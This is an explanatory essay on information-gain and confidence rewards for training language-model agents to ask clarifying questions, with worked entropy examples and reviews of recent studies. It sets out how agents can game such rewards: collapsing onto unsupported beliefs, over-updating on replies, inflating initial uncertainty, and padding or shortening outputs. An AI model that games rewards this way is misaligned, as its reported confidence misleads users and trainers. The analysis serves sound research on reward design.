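# How agents game rewards for reducing their own uncertainty: belief collapse and leading questions

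## How an agent's own uncertainty becomes its reward

Information-gain rewards are a way to train language-model agents to ask useful questions. In these agents, a large language model chooses actions such as searching, booking, editing files or writing to the user. People often leave something important out of their requests, and the agent must then either guess or ask. With an information-gain reward, the agent earns points whenever an answer reduces uncertainty about what the user wants, and a learning algorithm makes the behaviour that earned the points more frequent. But uncertainty is hard to measure. If the reward measures it using the agent's own probabilities, the agent may be able to earn points by becoming overconfident or by asking questions that suggest their own answers.

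### Why agents need training to ask

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that ordinary training teaches models to answer questions but gives them little guidance on when to ask one, so they tend to ask safe, generic questions. They tested this on τ-Bench, a set of simulated retail and airline service tasks. An agent working from vague instructions completed 15.4% of the tasks. When they added a small untrained model to ask clarifying questions, it intervened about four times per task and the success rate fell to 14.9%. After training with an information-gain reward, the same small model intervened 1.3 times per task and the success rate rose to 17.8%.

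Larger models also misjudge how much to ask. On *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with details deliberately removed, a language model judge flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of its trials that contained questions, and Gemini models for asking too little in 31% of theirs.

The obvious remedy is to let the agent attempt whole tasks and reward success. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, does this by having the policy (the model in training, which decides what to ask and when to answer) attempt the same task several times. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. If one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1 point, it scores about +1.7, and each failure scores about −0.6.

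When the only reward comes at the end, every choice in an attempt gets the same score. In an example from *T2SPO* (2026), a shopping agent's redundant search gets as much credit as the successful purchase that follows it. If every attempt fails, each one's reward equals the group average, so all the scores are zero. An agent that asked an excellent question but failed at the last step then scores the same as one that never asked. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) addresses this case.

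Rewarding the agent after every turn, meaning each question and its answer, can distinguish those two agents. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained tutoring and fitness agents this way, adding a bonus whenever an exchange improved the agent's prediction of the user's type. They justify the bonus with a theorem that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward is essentially the change in some function of the agent's belief. The agent should therefore learn faster without learning to do something else. But the theorem assumes a fixed rule for turning a conversation into a belief, so it doesn't apply when the policy supplies its own belief, because every training update changes the rule.

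### Four meanings, two bits

Suppose a user writes "Send the report to Sam". There are two reports, a quarterly and an annual one, and the address book lists Sam Lee and Sam Ortiz. That leaves four possible meanings:

- A: the quarterly report, to Lee
- B: the quarterly report, to Ortiz
- C: the annual report, to Lee
- D: the annual report, to Ortiz

A belief is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible things the user may want. Here the agent starts with 1/4 on each meaning. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is:

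H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum is over all the possibilities and is measured in bits. Four equally likely meanings give 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and complete certainty gives 0 bits.

Now the agent asks which report the user means, and the user truthfully replies "the quarterly one". To update correctly, the agent uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each meaning by the chance of hearing that reply if that meaning were correct, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The reply is certain under A and B and impossible under C and D, so the agent ends with 1/2 on A and 1/2 on B. The information gain is the drop in entropy from 2 bits to 1, so an agent rewarded for information gain earns 1 bit for this turn. Asking which Sam the user means would earn the other bit.

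Asking "Do you mean A?" gains less on average than asking which report, 0.81 bits against a certain 1 bit. One time in four the answer is yes, which gains 2 bits. Otherwise the answer is no, which leaves three possible meanings and gains only 0.42 bits. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) grades models' questions by this expected gain, calculated before the answer arrives. If the belief is updated correctly, the expected gain equals the mutual information between the answer and the user's intent, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other, and is never negative. This equality does not apply to a belief that changes for reasons other than the evidence.

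During training, a simulated user usually answers the agent's questions in place of a real person. This is typically a second language model with the hidden intent in its instructions. The training data also include the gold answer, which is the correct answer or true intent, but the entropy formula doesn't use it. If the gold answer is A, an agent that ends up certain of D still gains 2 bits, the same as an agent that ends up certain of A. Designers like that the formula doesn't need gold answers, which are expensive or missing in many real settings, but this also lets agents game the reward.

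### Entropy over the attributes of a diagram

In *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) reward their agent, Nous, only for narrowing its belief about the diagram a user wants. Nous interviews the user about a scientific diagram before an image generator draws it. The paper describes a diagram as a list of attributes, such as its layout, colours, the number and type of components, and the connections between them. Nous's starting belief is based on how often each value occurs in a corpus of 1,000 published figures. Sun and colleagues treat the attributes as independent, so they can calculate the total entropy by adding up each attribute's entropy.

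In each turn, Nous asks a question, and a simulated user called the Oracle, which has the specification of a real diagram, gives a templated answer. Another language model parses the answer into attribute values. The entropy of each attribute the answer settles falls to zero, and the reward is the total entropy those attributes had before the question. In the report-and-Sam example, the choice of report and the choice of recipient would be two attributes worth 1 bit each. If 90% of the figures in the corpus had one layout and the other 10% all had a second, layout would have only 0.47 bits of entropy, and a question about it would earn that much whichever layout the user wanted.

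This calculation doesn't use Nous's own probabilities. The belief comes from the corpus counts and the parser, so Nous cannot raise its reward by becoming more confident. This protection follows from the design, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. The parser is still a weak point. Entropy falls to zero whatever value the parser records, so a misread answer would receive the same reward as a correctly read one. Sun and colleagues rely on the Oracle's templated replies to keep the parsing accurate.

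The training adds no reward for a correct or attractive diagram. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and a separate round of supervised training teaches it to write the final description. The main version trains offline. Several models propose questions, the simulation scores them once, and the model learns from the stored scores through an adapted form of GRPO. A version that generated new questions during training did about as well, collecting 115.8 bits per conversation compared with 120.5 for the main version.

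Those totals measure the same quantity as the reward, so they are weak evidence that Nous understood anyone better. Judgements of the finished diagrams are stronger evidence. With one of the study's two image generators, Nous won 68% of its pairwise comparisons as judged by humans, while GPT-5, prompted with examples, won 45%. Sun and colleagues also trained a variant that earned one point per settled attribute, however predictable the attribute was. It finished in 13.6 turns instead of 20.3, but it drifted towards broad, unimportant questions and won only 28% of its comparisons. So an entropy reward can teach good questioning, at least when the simulated user is truthful and the policy plays no part in forming the belief.

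### Consensus among sampled answers

For open-ended questions, which have no list of attributes to count, *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) builds the belief from the policy's own answers. The paper's agent, InfoReasoner, queries a search engine rather than a person, so its results apply to questioning users only by analogy.

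To score a search, the method samples two batches of answers from the current policy, one without the retrieved documents and one with them. Each batch has 12 answers as standard. Because different wordings can express the same answer, a separate entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another, sorts the answers into groups. "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" go in the same group because each implies the other. Adding up the policy's probabilities for the answers in each group gives a belief over meanings, and the entropy of that belief is called semantic entropy. The information gain is the semantic entropy without the documents minus the semantic entropy with them.

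If the first 12 answers split evenly over four groups and carry equal weight, semantic entropy is 2 bits. If all 12 answers agree once the documents are in the prompt, entropy is zero and the search earns a reward of 2 bits. The reward is for agreement, whether or not the answer is correct. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a positive value means belief has concentrated on one answer "even if the answer itself is not yet verified as correct". A separate model sorts the answers into groups, but the probabilities come from the policy.

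Hu and colleagues also prove that the reductions in entropy along any path add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, and they take this as a reason to reward each step. But the sum is just as large when the agent ends up confident in a wrong answer.

In the paper's pseudocode, the training reward depends on the gold answer, although parts of the text describe the training signal as the drop in semantic entropy, which is the consensus reward. The pseudocode takes the rise in the log-probability of the group that contains the gold answer, averages it over the searches, multiplies it by a weight, and adds 1 point if the final answer matches the gold answer exactly. With a weight of 0.6, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 34.6% accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks, against 29.9% with the information term switched off. The benefit was sensitive to the weight, and at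 0.8 accuracy was 30.4%. These results support a reward that depends on the truth, but they don't show what would happen to a policy trained on consensus alone.

Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, study a purer case in film recommendation, where the reward uses no gold answer and the beliefs come from the assistant's own samples. They have a small model list five films for a user, five times, and compute the entropy of the recommendations, giving higher ranks more weight. They repeat this after the next exchange with a simulated user and reward the drop in entropy. The gains were modest. On ReDial, a collection of conversations about films, the trained assistant reached the right film in 31.6% of simulated conversations, compared with 30.0% for one trained with a rival reward that used the right film.

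But Bai and colleagues used their scores only to select training examples and to mark which of two responses was better. The scores were set before training began, so the model could not have improved them by growing overconfident during training. Bai and colleagues leave GRPO, in which new scores would come from the policy as it changes, to future work.

*Prism* (Liao, Liao and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to a closed loop. The model asks clarifying questions about complicated requests, such as planning a trip. The reward for a series of questions depends on how confidently the model then writes its final output, with extra weight on words that carry the user's intent, such as the name of the destination. Liao and colleagues fine-tune the model on high-reward dialogues, use the fine-tuned model to generate new ones, and repeat. Overconfidence picked up in one round could therefore influence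 which dialogues the model learns from in the next.

### What is measured, and who measures it

Two questions separate all these designs better than their names do, since nearly everyone calls the reward "information gain".

A reward for reducing uncertainty can be positive even when the agent becomes more confident in the wrong meaning. Suppose a request has four equally likely meanings and the user wants A, but the agent comes to put 0.7 on B and 0.1 on each of the others. Entropy has fallen from 2 bits to 1.36, so a reward for a narrower belief is +0.64 bits. A reward for more probability on the truth is −1.32 bits, because the probability of A has fallen from 0.25 to 0.1. ΔBelief-RL, the method in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), scores turns by the change in probability on the true target, as does IGPO, which *A²TGPO* (2026) takes as its starting point.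 Another method, InfoPO, needs no list of meanings because it measures whether the user's reply changed what the agent does next.

Designers disagree about whose probabilities to use in the measurement. Deng and colleagues score each question with the policy's own model, arguing that the reward should reflect the policy's own change of belief. They keep the scoring step out of the calculation that adjusts the model's weights, so an update cannot push the score up directly, but the adjusted weights still produce the next scores. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a frozen model instead, because a score that comes from the policy can drift as the policy changes, and *CIGPO* (2026) does the same for an agent that reads documents. Sun and colleagues avoid the choice by using their corpus counts. That works for diagrams, where someone can list the attributes in advance, but it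 is hard to see what one would count when a user might want anything.

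## Why measured uncertainty can fall without new information

Statisticians have used entropy to value questions since at least 1956, when Lindley wanted to compare experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* explains that Lindley valued an experiment by the negative entropy of the belief it produces, so the best experiment leaves the least uncertainty on average. Bayes' rule determines the belief in that setting, but a language model's belief comes from its weights, and nothing forces it to follow Bayes' rule.

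### What Bayes' rule guarantees

Write p(m) for the starting probability of meaning m, and p(m|r) for its probability after the user gives reply r. Bayes' rule says

p(m|r) = p(r|m) p(m) / p(r)

where p(r|m) is the chance of that reply if m is correct and p(r) is its overall chance. Multiply both sides by p(r) and add up over all possible replies. For any one meaning, the chances of the different replies sum to 1, which leaves

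Σᵣ p(r) p(m|r) = p(m)

The average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is, equals the earlier belief. If an agent expects to be more confident in A after asking, it should be more confident in A already.

The mutual information between the meaning M and the reply R is

I(M;R) = Σ p(m,r) log₂ [p(m|r) / p(m)]

where p(m,r) is the probability that the meaning is m and the reply is r. Splitting the logarithm gives two sums. The one with p(m|r) is minus the average entropy after the reply. In the one with p(m), adding up p(m,r) over the replies gives back p(m), by the averaging rule, and what remains is the starting entropy. Therefore

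I(M;R) = H(M) − Σᵣ p(r) H(M|r)

and the right-hand side is the expected drop in entropy. It can't be negative, because a mixture of several beliefs is at least as spread out as those beliefs are on average, and here the mixture is the starting belief. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the expected drop can't exceed the entropy of the reply. A yes-or-no question brings at most 1 bit on average, and a fully predictable reply brings nothing.

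Suppose the user who asks to send a report to Sam usually sends the quarterly report to Lee. The correct belief now starts at 85% on A and 5% on each of B, C and D, which is 0.85 bits of entropy. The agent asks "Do you mean A?" A yes has an 85% chance and removes all 0.85 bits. A no leaves three equally likely meanings and 1.58 bits, so entropy rises by 0.74 bits even though the agent has learned something important. The average drop is 0.61 bits, which is the mutual information. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) states that an observation reduces entropy on average, but not necessarily in each case.

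For a correct belief, the reward is therefore a good one, and recent theory supports it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or switch on a display of random digits and colours. A reward for surprising observations favours only agents that skip the inspection, because the display stays unpredictable for ever. Total information gain doesn't have this flaw in a simpler class of problems, where there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some starting probability, and later rewards count as much as early ones. In these problems, an agent that gathers strictly better evidence always scores higher.

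### When the reported belief is wrong

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* traces today's information rewards partly to MacKay's 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, which derives three criteria for choosing what to measure. All three assume that the list of hypotheses is correct, which the paper warns "may prove to be their main weakness". If the user wants both reports sent to Lee, an agent that considers only A, B, C and D can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still become certain of something false. Similarly, according to *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015), expected information gain equals expected uncertainty reduction only if the model is well specified.

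Self-measured rewards, which use the current policy's own probabilities, add another problem. The list can be complete and the probabilities on it still wrong. Let p be the correct belief given the evidence so far, and b the belief that the model reports. The reward for a turn is

H(b before) − H(b after)

The reward formula includes neither p nor the user's true intent, so an agent gets the same reward whether it is certain of the right meaning or the wrong one.

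Go back to the original version of the request, with 25% on each meaning. The agent receives no answer at all, but b moves to 97% on A and 1% on each of the others. The entropy of b was 2 bits. It is now

0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 3 × 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits

The agent earns a reward of about 1.76 bits without learning anything. The correct belief p still assigns 25% to each meaning, with 2 bits of entropy, and the user wants something other than A three times in four. This is belief collapse, in which a belief concentrates on one possibility without evidence to justify it.

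The move breaks the averaging rule. Silence is the only possible reply here, so there is only one possible later belief, which must equal the earlier one, and the mutual information is zero. Measuring how far the belief moved, instead of how much narrower it became, wouldn't help, because the usual measure of movement, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also comes to 1.76 bits. A proper scoring rule, which gives its best expected score to a belief that matches the true probabilities, would penalise the move. If the score were the log-probability of the true meaning, the move would lower the agent's score by about 3 bits on average.

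Hu and colleagues, who reward an agent for useful searches, prove that expected gain is never negative if the agent makes consistent Bayesian updates, but they acknowledge that language-model agents "are not perfect Bayesian updaters". They discuss a misleading document that makes the model less certain, and they consider the resulting negative reward a useful penalty. But the entropy formula rewards the opposite error, in which the model becomes more certain than the document justifies. It also penalises an agent that correctly learns its favourite guess was wrong, like the one above that heard "no" and lost 0.74 bits.

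*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used the averaging rule to test how far real models depart from Bayes' rule. Models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model read the output and put a number on the belief expressed at the beginning and at the end. If the averaging rule holds, the starting belief shouldn't predict the direction of the change. But it did across models, subjects and prompts, with beliefs tending to move further in the direction they already leaned. Where the right answer was known, more drift was associated with lower accuracy.

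A model that drifts from 80% to 90% confidence in its answer to a yes-or-no question lowers its entropy from 0.72 to 0.47 bits, so a reward based on its own measured uncertainty would give it 0.25 bits for the drift. But He et al. measured beliefs expressed in text, and a reward computed from token probabilities might behave differently. The earlier research they review is mixed. Models can follow Bayes' rule when they see a long run of coin flips, but not when they infer a user's preferences over several rounds of conversation, which is much closer to what a questioning agent does.

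### Three ways to raise the total

Suppose the entropy of b goes from 2 bits to 1.5 after the first turn and to 0.24 after the second. The rewards are 0.5 and 1.26 bits, and the 1.5 cancels when they are added. The same cancelling over any number of turns gives the result that Hu and colleagues proved:

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

The total reward depends only on H₀, the entropy at the start, and H_T, the entropy after the last turn, so an agent can't earn more by splitting one discovery over several questions. But it can earn more by making H₀ too high or by making H_T too low, which it can do in two ways.

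**An agent can lower its final entropy without evidence**, as in the collapse from 25% to 97%. The closest observations come from models trained on reasoning problems, where there is no user to question. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), training that rewards low entropy is useful only if the model's confidence tracks its correctness, and it may eventually produce overconfidence and worse reasoning. The analogy is imperfect because this training rewards certainty at any point, whereas an information-gain reward is given only for becoming more certain.

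An agent can earn extra reward by updating too far on a real answer. Suppose the user replies "the usual one", and users who want the quarterly report say this twice as often as users who want the annual one. The correct belief becomes 1/3 each on A and B and 1/6 each on C and D, a gain of only 0.08 bits. An agent that treats the reply as ruling out the annual report puts 1/2 each on A and B and earns a full bit, about twelve times as much. An agent can do the same with a user who agrees with whatever it suggests, since that user's "yes" carries little information. The results of He and colleagues make it plausible that models update too far, but they didn't train anything with an information-gain reward, so the claim that such a reward makes the problem worse is derived rather than tested.

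**Reporting too much uncertainty at the start.** Suppose an earlier message makes it 97% likely that the user means A. An agent that reports 25% on each meaning, asks anyway and becomes certain earns 2 bits instead of 0.24. This too is only a derivation. Rewards for improvement can be gamed in the same way in other tasks. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart, look at the result and revise the code. One reward they describe includes a bonus whenever the revision scores higher than the first attempt, so in principle a model could earn the bonus by making its first attempt worse.

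GRPO gives some protection against inflated starting uncertainty. All attempts at a request begin from the same prompt, so if the trainer measures the starting belief directly from that prompt, H₀ is the same for every attempt and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Tang and colleagues do something similar in one stage of their training, where every attempt in a group shares one first draft and only the revisions are trained, so a bad draft doesn't give any attempt an advantage. The protection fails if attempts can differ before the first measurement. For example, an agent that writes its own list of possible meanings could pad it from four equally likely meanings to eight, which would raise the starting uncertainty from 2 bits to 3.

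The cancellation also depends on counting both gains and losses. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* rewards increases in the log-probability of the true target and clips decreases to zero. If the target's probability falls from 25% to 12.5% and returns to 25% twice, the changes in log-probability sum to zero, but the clipped rewards sum to 2 bits. In principle, an agent could be rewarded repeatedly for regaining probability it had lost, even though this reward uses the true answer. The paper doesn't report that its agents did so. Its method also penalises extra turns, and clipping gave the most stable training of the options it compared.

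### How training finds these routes

GRPO can teach an agent this behavior even if the agent has no intent to cheat. It needs only some variation between attempts and a reward that ranks them. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the Sam request. In one, it asks which report the user means, updates its belief correctly and earns 1 bit. In another, it writes that the user almost certainly means the quarterly report for Lee, its belief collapses to 97%, and it earns 1.76 bits. The other two attempts ask vague questions and earn nothing. GRPO then scores the useful question at about +0.42, the collapse at +1.44 and each vague question at −0.93. The update makes the unsupported assertion more likely and gives it more than three times the weight of the useful question.

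A reward for completing the task discourages belief collapse only when collapse changes what the agent does. An agent that asks both which report and which Sam the user means can reach zero entropy and earn the full 2 bits, just as an agent that guesses can. If the reward also includes a point for completing the task, the agent that asks does better, which is a good reason to keep that point. But suppose the agent has learned that the user wants the quarterly report and has no turns left to ask about Sam. It must pick Lee or Ortiz, and it will be right half the time whether it reports 50% or 100% confidence in its choice. Reporting 100% earns an extra bit without making the agent less likely to complete the task.

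The same weights also produce the questions and the belief, so an update aimed at one can change the other. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler, 2016) describes this in neural networks that look at an image a few pixels at a time and predict what it shows. The paper splits the training gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, into a part that changes which questions the network asks and a part that improves its predictions from the answers it already gets. The network uses most of its weights for both asking and predicting.

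Bachman and colleagues reward each question by how much it improves the network's predictions, scored against the true image, so the second part of the gradient makes beliefs more accurate. If the reward were based on the entropy of the belief, the second part would make beliefs narrower, whether or not they were right. Standard GRPO omits it, but an update that makes confident statements about A more likely can still raise the probability of A the next time the model scores itself.

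In theory, this kind of collapse eventually shrinks the available reward. If the overconfidence spreads to the starting belief, there is less entropy left to remove, and a model that begins at 97% on A can earn at most 0.24 bits. GRPO doesn't prevent this, because the starting entropy cancels within each group. Once every attempt starts and ends almost certain, all the rewards are close to zero and the information-gain term no longer encourages the model to ask questions.

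## Belief collapse in training

Most of the evidence on how training with a confidence reward affects models comes from reasoning tasks, mainly mathematics problems, which a model answers in a single turn without asking questions. Like the entropy rewards for questioning agents, confidence rewards need no answer key.

These experiments reward a model for being certain rather than for becoming more certain, but they are still relevant to questioning agents. When all the attempts in a GRPO group start with the same entropy, both rewards favour the attempt with the lowest final entropy. A more important difference is that a questioning agent receives replies from a user, and this evidence can give it good reason to become more confident, while a model solving a maths problem has only its own reasoning.

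### One step of sharpening

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidence rewards sharpen whatever the model already believes. (A different group wrote *Martingale Score*.) Its main example is majority voting, in which the model attempts the same problem several times and each attempt that gives the most common answer earns 1 point. That answer doesn't have to be right or get more than half the votes.

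Suppose the trainer wants the policy to earn these points without moving far from where it is now, and sets a penalty of strength β on moving. By a standard result, the best policy multiplies the probability of each rewarded response by e^(1/β) and then rescales. If the favourite answer has probability p, a full step takes it to

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Take the request to send the report to Sam, and suppose the model reads it as A in 40% of its attempts and as B, C and D in 20% each. Let e^(1/β) be 3. The first step moves A to 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%, and the other three meanings share the rest. Repeating the step gives:

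| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in A | 40% | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| Belief in each of B, C and D | 20% | 11% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.92 | 1.45 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

The model's chance of answering correctly rises from 40% to 95% if the user wants A, but falls from 20% to 1.8% if the user wants B. The rewards and the drop in entropy are the same in both cases.

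Sharpening can also improve accuracy while ruining calibration. Suppose the starting belief was correct, so that 40% of users who send this request want A and 20% want each of the others. A model that samples its answer from that belief is right 28% of the time. After three steps it is right 39% of the time, because it nearly always picks the likeliest meaning, but it is now 95% confident in a meaning that only 40% of users want. An accuracy test would show a clear gain, and a reward based on entropy would count 1.54 bits of uncertainty as resolved. These figures are calculated rather than measured in an experiment, but they are a reason to be careful with the accuracy results below.

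He et al. prove that repeated majority voting drives the policy towards complete certainty in the answer it initially favours, provided that this answer remains the favourite and every update makes some progress. They only sketch a proof for most of the other confidence rewards, and one of these, self-certainty, doesn't fit the sketch. They also checked the majority-voting result on four maths problems, with 1,024 attempts per step. The most common answer's share of the attempts rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to at least 98.5% on every problem after 50 steps.

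### Rising reward, falling accuracy

He and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training. They trained it with GRPO on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, normally with eight attempts per problem, and tested it on problems from three sets of American mathematics competitions. When the reward came from majority voting, accuracy at first matched or beat that of a run that used the correct answers, then fell while the reward kept rising.

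Researchers tried to prevent belief collapse by tuning the training settings. For five confidence rewards, they varied the sampling randomness, the update batch size, the number of attempts and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. A longer run combining the most stable settings still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

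More attempts per problem made majority voting fail sooner. With 32 attempts the model collapsed within 180 steps and with 16 within 220, while with eight or fewer it lasted a full pass through the training data. Adding attempts makes the vote more reliable at identifying the model's favourite answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so training pushes the model harder towards it. The penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps at the strength tested.

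The five rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What earns a high score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Giving the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy over possible next words | Repetitive padding |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the words written | Repetitive padding |
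| Probability | High probability of the whole response | Very short answers |

The last two failures follow from the formulas. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model writes one at a time. If every token has probability 0.9, a response of 2 tokens has probability 0.81 and one of 20 tokens has probability 0.12, so the model learns to be brief. Averaging over tokens removes that pressure but rewards longer, repetitive text, because once a text starts repeating itself, each next token is almost certain. If 100 tokens of reasoning average 0.5 bits of entropy each, adding 400 repeated tokens at 0.01 bits each lowers the average to about 0.11 bits.

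He and colleagues say majority voting declined more slowly partly because it compares whole answers and ignores their wording. Among the questioning and searching agents, Hu and colleagues' consensus reward is closest to majority voting, since it groups sampled answers by meaning. *Prism* scores the model's confidence in the words of its final output, so it seems easier to game by changing the output's length or repeating text. This is a guess based on the reward formulas, because nobody in these experiments trained either agent until it collapsed.

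### When confidence helps

Sharpening can improve accuracy if the model's most probable answer is usually right. This is a weaker condition than calibration. In the Sam example, sharpening improved accuracy because A was the most likely meaning, even though the model ended up far too confident.

To see whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces preferences, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 cases the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training made the model more confident in it. In the other three, the top answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's top answer was initially wrong.

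Training that teaches a model something false on one problem can still improve its answers to others. Researchers picked six training problems on which the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong, trained on each separately, and tested two problems the model had not trained on. Both test answers went from wrong to right. A general increase in confidence can help wherever the model already leans towards the right answer.

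Collapse also depended on the amount of data. With majority voting over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more ended in collapse. Training on 32 problems improved results on competition problems outside the set, even when the model's most common answers to the training problems were almost always wrong. He and colleagues suggest that a model can overfit a few problems without changing much elsewhere. After 600 steps, the run with 32 problems had moved about half as far from the starting model as the run with 512. This is encouraging for adapting a model to a small test set, but a questioning agent trained on thousands of varied requests is closer to the case that collapsed.

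Some models train for longer than others before their beliefs collapse. He et al. propose the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards from majority voting agree with the answer key. By then, almost every attempt gives a popular wrong answer and earns full marks for it. Under settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models reached this point after 14 to 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers, so the measure could help developers choose a model to train, using 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs. The training needs no correct answers, but detecting the collapse as the paper defines it requires an answer key, even though the paper describes the measure as needing no correct answers.

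Larger models were not more stable in training. Qwen3-4B became unstable sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, and in another model family, the 8-billion-parameter model failed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter one. All four models are small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for the largest models.

### The case for confidence rewards

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RENT, a method that rewards a model for low average entropy over the tokens of its response. After RENT training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reported accuracy rose from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high school mathematics competition, and from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

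Some of that improvement may come from writing answers in the expected format. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this by rewarding only the format, which brought the AIME score to 15.6%, as did a random reward. Most of the AIME gain therefore seems to come from the confidence reward.

The RENT researchers trained and tested on the same questions, except on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. This isn't cheating, because the model never saw the answers and the purpose was to adapt to the test questions. But it means that two of the training sets, AIME with 30 problems and another competition set with 83, fall in the size range where He and colleagues found no collapse. On GSM8K, which has separate test questions, RENT beat the format-only reward for three of the six models and did slightly worse for the other three.

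Prabhudesai and colleagues also measured which tokens' confidence best predicted a correct answer before training. Confidence over the last part of the response was a good predictor, but confidence in the final answer's tokens was a poor one, and they conclude that it is not well calibrated. A questioning agent's reward relies on much the same kind of confidence if it is computed from the model's probabilities for a short list of meanings or answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that confidence and accuracy rose together in their runs, but warn that overconfidence could make the method "fail catastrophically".

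The other method, Intuitor, comes from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*. It uses self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform spread over its whole vocabulary. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems and compared it with the same model trained by GRPO on correct answers:

| Test | Before training | Correct answers | Self-certainty |
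|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting what code does) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

The model trained with the confidence reward did almost as well in mathematics as the one trained with the answer key, and better on code, although neither had trained on code. This may be because trained models wrote out more of their reasoning before answering. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, also improved.

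These results are compatible with the later collapse that He and colleagues found. The main runs with the smaller models lasted 58 steps, roughly one pass through the data, and self-certainty was one of the two rewards that declined slowest. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes and found that accuracy held with self-certainty but declined steadily with an entropy reward. When they used the entropy reward on the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model wrote the same character over and over after a few updates, whatever the prompt.

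Intuitor failed when the model had too little knowledge to build on. Llama3.2-3B-Base solved almost none of the maths problems at the start and did not improve. Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then declined when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was three times the value that worked.

### Optimising certainty directly

Zhao and colleagues also tried optimizing self-certainty directly. Normal Intuitor training uses self-certainty only as a score that GRPO compares across responses. The direct version differentiates self-certainty itself, so each update changes the weights in whatever way raises it fastest. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

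This experiment comes closest to the split Bachman and colleagues described between learning which questions to ask and learning to predict from the answers. A direct update can make the model's probabilities narrower without improving what it writes. GRPO has to find responses that happen to come with high certainty, so it raises certainty more slowly but often improves the model's reasoning in the process.

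Deng and colleagues block the direct route to collapse in their clarifying agent by keeping the scoring step out of the update, and the Intuitor result suggests they were right to. But He and colleagues also used GRPO, with the confidence measure only as a score, and still saw collapse. Blocking the direct route therefore removes the fastest way to fail but does not prevent slower collapse. Using a fixed model as the scorer may not help, since in Intuitor's own comparison a fixed scorer was easier to exploit than one that changed with the policy.

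### Overconfidence without a confidence reward

Training can make models overconfident even when the reward depends only on correct answers. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's maths problems with GRPO and an answer key. Before training, the model gave higher probability to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right.

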